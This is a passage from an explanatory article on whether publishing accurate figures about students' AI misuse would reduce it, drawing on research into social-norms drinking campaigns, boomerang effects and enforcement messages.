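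Even OpenAI would not see what teenagers did if they took the question to another company's chatbot. If the reminder drove many of them away, OpenAI would see fewer shortcuts in its logs even though students were taking the same shortcuts elsewhere. A school could help by recording how well the same students do on supervised tests of the homework material, since those who copied answers from any chatbot should do worse. OpenAI would also have to publish the result, which might show that its reminders send customers to competitors.

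## Would publishing accurate figures reduce misuse?

Publishing accurate figures on AI misuse would probably reduce it by a few percentage points at best, and could increase it if the true figure is higher than students think. Dartmouth advises colleges to share what students report about their AI use, along with clear guidance on what is appropriate. The aim is to ease the pressure to keep up, which 39% of American college students feel. Nobody seems to have tested this approach on AI misuse, but American colleges began trying the same idea on drinking more than 25 years ago.

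### Posters about moderate drinking

According to KQED's *Is Everyone Using AI?*, colleges worried that their warnings about binge drinking were encouraging students to get drunk. Many switched to telling students that most of them drank in moderation. A typical poster read "Most students have five or fewer drinks when they party". Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2007) explain in *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms* that most students overestimate how much their peers drink and judge their own drinking by what they think is normal. By 2002, nearly half of 746 colleges surveyed had adopted some form of the approach.

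Some early results were impressive. *Studies Find Social Norms Strategy Reduces Drinking at Colleges* reports that two campaigns for athletes at six colleges cut the number who drank more than once a week by 32%.

The first national evaluation, *Perception and reality* (Wechsler, Nelson and colleagues, 2003), found no such benefit. It used surveys from 1997, 1999 and 2001 to compare 37 colleges that ran campaigns with 61 that didn't. None of seven measures of drinking fell at the campaign colleges, and two rose. The campaigns may not have caused the rise, because colleges chose whether to run one and those with heavier drinking were more likely to do so. Michael Haines, a leading promoter of the approach, blamed the results on poor execution. He told reporters that some colleges went from a conference to "slapping some posters up", according to The Communication Initiative's *Perception and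 Reality*.

In *A Multisite Randomized Trial of Social Norms Marketing Campaigns*, DeJong, Schneider and colleagues (2006) randomly assigned 18 colleges to run a campaign or not, and surveyed students before the campaigns and three years later. Students at the campaign colleges gave lower estimates of their peers' drinking than students at the other colleges, and drank less themselves. But when the researchers allowed for the change in beliefs, the effect on drinking shrank by 16% to 40%, depending on the measure. Most of the effect may therefore have come from something other than the change in beliefs, though a survey that measured beliefs badly would give the same result.

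The same team repeated the trial at 14 other colleges and reported in 2009 that this time the campaigns had changed neither beliefs nor drinking. The researchers suggested that campaigns may work less well where many shops and bars sell alcohol near the campus.

*Social norms information for alcohol misuse in university and college students* (Foxcroft, Moreira and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 70 randomised studies with 44,958 students for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. Most of the studies gave students personal feedback comparing their own drinking with what others really drink. After four months or more, students who got any social norms information had about 0.9 fewer drinks a week than those who didn't, from an average of 13.7, a difference of 0.08 standard deviations. The share of binge drinkers fell from 43.9% to 41.2%, compared with a drop of 7.4 percentage points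 in studies that followed students for up to three months, so the effect probably fades.

Campaigns did worse than personal feedback. In two campaign trials with 4,943 students, the difference in how often students drank was 0.01 of a standard deviation, or less than one day a year. The margin of error runs from about seven fewer drinking days a year to five more. Feedback given face to face cut drinking by about 17 days a year. Foxcroft and colleagues also found signs that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished, and they judged all the benefits too small to matter for policy. (*New Meta-Analysis of Social Norms Interventions* (2015), a blog post about an earlier version of the review, pointed out that it covered only three campaigns.)

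Making people's beliefs about their peers more accurate may not change their behavior. *Process and outcome evaluation of a social norms approach intervention* evaluated a recent Belgian campaign by comparing students in Antwerp, where the university and the city ran it, with students in Ghent, where nobody did. The campaign made students' beliefs about their peers' drinking more accurate but had no significant effect on how much they drank.

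### Why a true average can backfire

Telling people the average can make those who behave better than average behave worse, which is called the boomerang effect. In the best-known demonstration, Schultz and colleagues read the electricity meters of 290 households in San Marcos, California, and left each household a message with its recent consumption, the neighbourhood average and energy-saving tips. On half the messages, chosen at random, a researcher also drew a happy face if the household had used less than average or a sad face if it had used more. The face was the injunctive part of the message, meaning that it showed approval or disapproval.

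A second message followed a week later, and the researchers took the final meter readings three weeks after that. The table shows the change in daily consumption from the baseline, in kilowatt-hours. At baseline, the heavy users averaged about 21 kilowatt-hours a day and the light users about 10.

| Household and message | After the first message | After the second message |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy users, average only | −1.22 | −1.03 |
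| Heavy users, average and sad face | −1.72 | −1.23 |
| Light users, average only | +0.89 | +0.98 |
| Light users, average and happy face | +0.24 | +0.10 |

Without the faces, households that had used little electricity increased their use by almost enough to cancel the savings of those that had used a lot. The average household saved 0.05 kilowatt-hours a day in the first week, compared with 0.62 when the researchers drew a face.

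The experiment is less conclusive about the boomerang itself, because every household got a message, leaving no untreated group for comparison. Households that happen to use little electricity in one fortnight, perhaps because they are away, tend to use more in the next, and this alone could explain why light users who got no happy face used more. It can't explain why light users who got one behaved differently, because the researchers assigned the faces at random. But the published test results imply that this difference could be due to chance in the first week (0.65 kilowatt-hours) and was only just statistically significant in the three weeks after the second message (0.88 kilowatt-hours).

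The same thing could happen with AI misuse in two ways. If a college published an average, such as "the typical student had AI write two assignments this year", a student who had done it once or never would learn that she was below the norm. Publishing the share of students who misuse AI avoids this, but it can still raise the estimates of students who had guessed too low, as happened with lying in Rauhut's die-roll experiment. Estimates of how many students underestimate their peers' drinking range from a fifth to nearly a half.

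Schultz and colleagues also warn that saying most students have "four or fewer drinks" makes abstaining look deviant. Likewise, a poster with the message that most students use AI only to explain difficult concepts could make a student who doesn't use it at all seem unusual.

### The true figure has to be lower than students think

A correction can reduce misuse only if students overestimate it. In the earlier worked example, 20% of students misuse AI but people believe that 50% do. If b is 0.2 and students fully accept the true figure, misuse falls to 14%. But people rarely accept a figure in full. If students' belief moved only as far towards the true figure as the parents' did in the October experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues, it would fall from 50% to about 39%, and misuse would fall from 20% to just under 18%. That is close to the drop in binge drinking that Cochrane found.

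Underreporting is a bigger problem, because it makes a college's published figure too low. The Dartmouth researchers say it is "undoubtedly" part of the reason for the gap in their survey (Whitford, 2026, *Students Say They Don’t Use AI in Harmful Ways, but Peers Do*).

Suppose that 8% of a college's students admit to pasting AI text, 20% actually do, and the average student guesses 15%. Publishing the 8% figure would lower students' guesses and perhaps reduce misuse slightly, while publishing the accurate 20% would raise both. So the college would do better with the wrong figure, at least until someone ran a list experiment and students learned the true rate. They would then have little reason to believe the college's next figure.

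Nobody knows whether students, on average, overestimate or underestimate how many of their peers paste AI text, because the widely reported 50% figure doesn't measure their guesses.

A campaign can also make its own survey less reliable. Once a college publicises that only 8% of students paste AI text, admitting to it becomes more embarrassing, and fewer students may admit it the next year even if just as many are pasting. The drinking studies have the same weakness because they relied on students' own reports. To find out whether its campaign had worked, a college would need to run a list experiment before and after it, or give supervised tests on material that students had covered at home.

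### Students have to believe it

Students may reject an accurate figure. Moore, Williams and colleagues (2013), in *An exploratory cluster randomised trial*, tested posters about drinking across 50 halls of residence at four Welsh universities. Little more than half of the students who answered the survey found the messages credible. In the halls that weren't supposed to have the posters, 43% of students saw them anyway. A university that tried different AI messages in different halls or courses would also have trouble telling their effects apart.

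Students' own observations make misuse seem more common than accurate figures would show, because the most visible members of a large group often aren't typical of it, according to *A century of pluralistic ignorance*. A poster with the accurate figures has to compete every day with the classmate who boasts about a chatbot essay.

A lecturer could let a class estimate its own rate of misuse with the coin-flip method in the room. Students would know that nobody had altered the result, but the estimate would be very imprecise. If 16% of a class of 200 had misused AI, the estimate could easily fall between about 2% and 30%. In a seminar of 30, it would be useless.

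Some health educators distrusted the drinking campaigns because the alcohol industry had put millions of dollars into them. An AI company that paid for posters about how few students cheat would invite the same suspicion, even if the figures were right.

### The figure has to be about misuse

Colleges have plenty of accurate figures on AI use, but publishing most of them would make misuse worse. In the heading for their 2026 results, Stephenson and Armstrong described AI use as "near universal". Gallup's *AI Is Routine for College Students, Despite Campus Limits* (2026) reports that 57% of students use AI weekly, many of them against their college's wishes. A student who doesn't distinguish use from misuse could take either finding as proof that everyone cheats.

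Students' beliefs about their peers' AI use also need little correcting. In the national Dartmouth survey, about 61% said they used AI to explain difficult concepts, and 58% said their peers did.

Misuse is harder to measure, because rules differ between courses and students disagree about what counts as cheating. Asking students whether they have handed in AI-written text in a course that forbade it would be better than asking whether they have "cheated", but those who never learned the rule would still answer wrongly.

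### What else could a college say?

Instead of publishing a figure for misuse, a college could send one of several other messages, which would also have to be true.

| Message | Example | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Disapproval | "Please don't hand in AI text as your own" | Students may ignore it if they think nobody checks |
| What students approve of | "Most students here think that handing in AI text is unfair to classmates" | They may say so in a survey but not mean it |
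| Enforcement | "We will ask one in ten of you to explain your essay in person" | Staff must really do it |
| Trend | "Fewer students handed in AI text this year than last" | It may not be so |

The simplest message is disapproval without a figure. In the petrified wood experiment, a plain "please don't" sign had the lowest theft rate. Nobody can learn from such a message that misuse is more common than they thought. Its weakness is that students have heard it before.

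Telling students that their classmates disapprove might help more, if they wrongly believe that nobody minds. Dartmouth's survey found that 70% of American students say take-home work has become unfair because of AI, but publishing that figure would be a mistake, because readers would take it to mean that many students cheat. The survey also found that 84% think using AI for writing can hurt students' writing skills. That figure doesn't show how many use it that way, but thinking that something is harmful isn't the same as disapproving of it, and it may not stop anyone. *Students Think AI Hurts Their Thinking. They Use It Anyway* (2026) describes surveys by RAND, a research organisation, in which the share of students who thought that AI harmed critical thinking rose from 54% to 67% during 2025. Over part of the same year, the share using it for homework help rose from 48% to 62%.

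Facts about enforcement worked best in the tax trials, where threats of audits and penalties raised compliance more than twice as much as appeals to morale did. They would also address one of the reasons students give for misuse. In a survey described by Republic World's *Students See AI as Helpful but Fear It Weakens Thinking Skills*, some students pointed to classmates who used AI without consequences, though the main reason was pressure to perform.

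It matters which facts a college publishes. A college of 30,000 that announces 400 proven cases may sound strict, but a student who thinks that 20% of students misuse AI will work out that only one in 15 got caught. Announcing that staff will interview students about a random tenth of all take-home essays doesn't reveal how many students cheat. A student who hands in eight chatbot essays would have a 57% chance of being interviewed about at least one. The interviews don't depend on AI detectors, which students can get around.

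Telling students that misuse is falling might persuade them to avoid it even while it is common, because a decline suggests that the norm is changing. But AI use is currently rising, and there is no good series of figures on misuse. Even if fewer students admitted to misuse, that could mean only that they had become more careful about what they said. None of the drinking or energy studies described here tested a message about a trend.

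Asking students which of these messages they would find persuasive is a poor way to choose among them. In *Normative Social Influence is Underdetected* (2008), Nolan, Schultz and colleagues surveyed 810 Californians about saving energy. Respondents rated what others did as the least important influence on their decisions, yet their beliefs about it predicted their behaviour better than anything else they were asked about. In the team's field experiment, telling people what others did changed their behaviour more than giving them other reasons to save energy.
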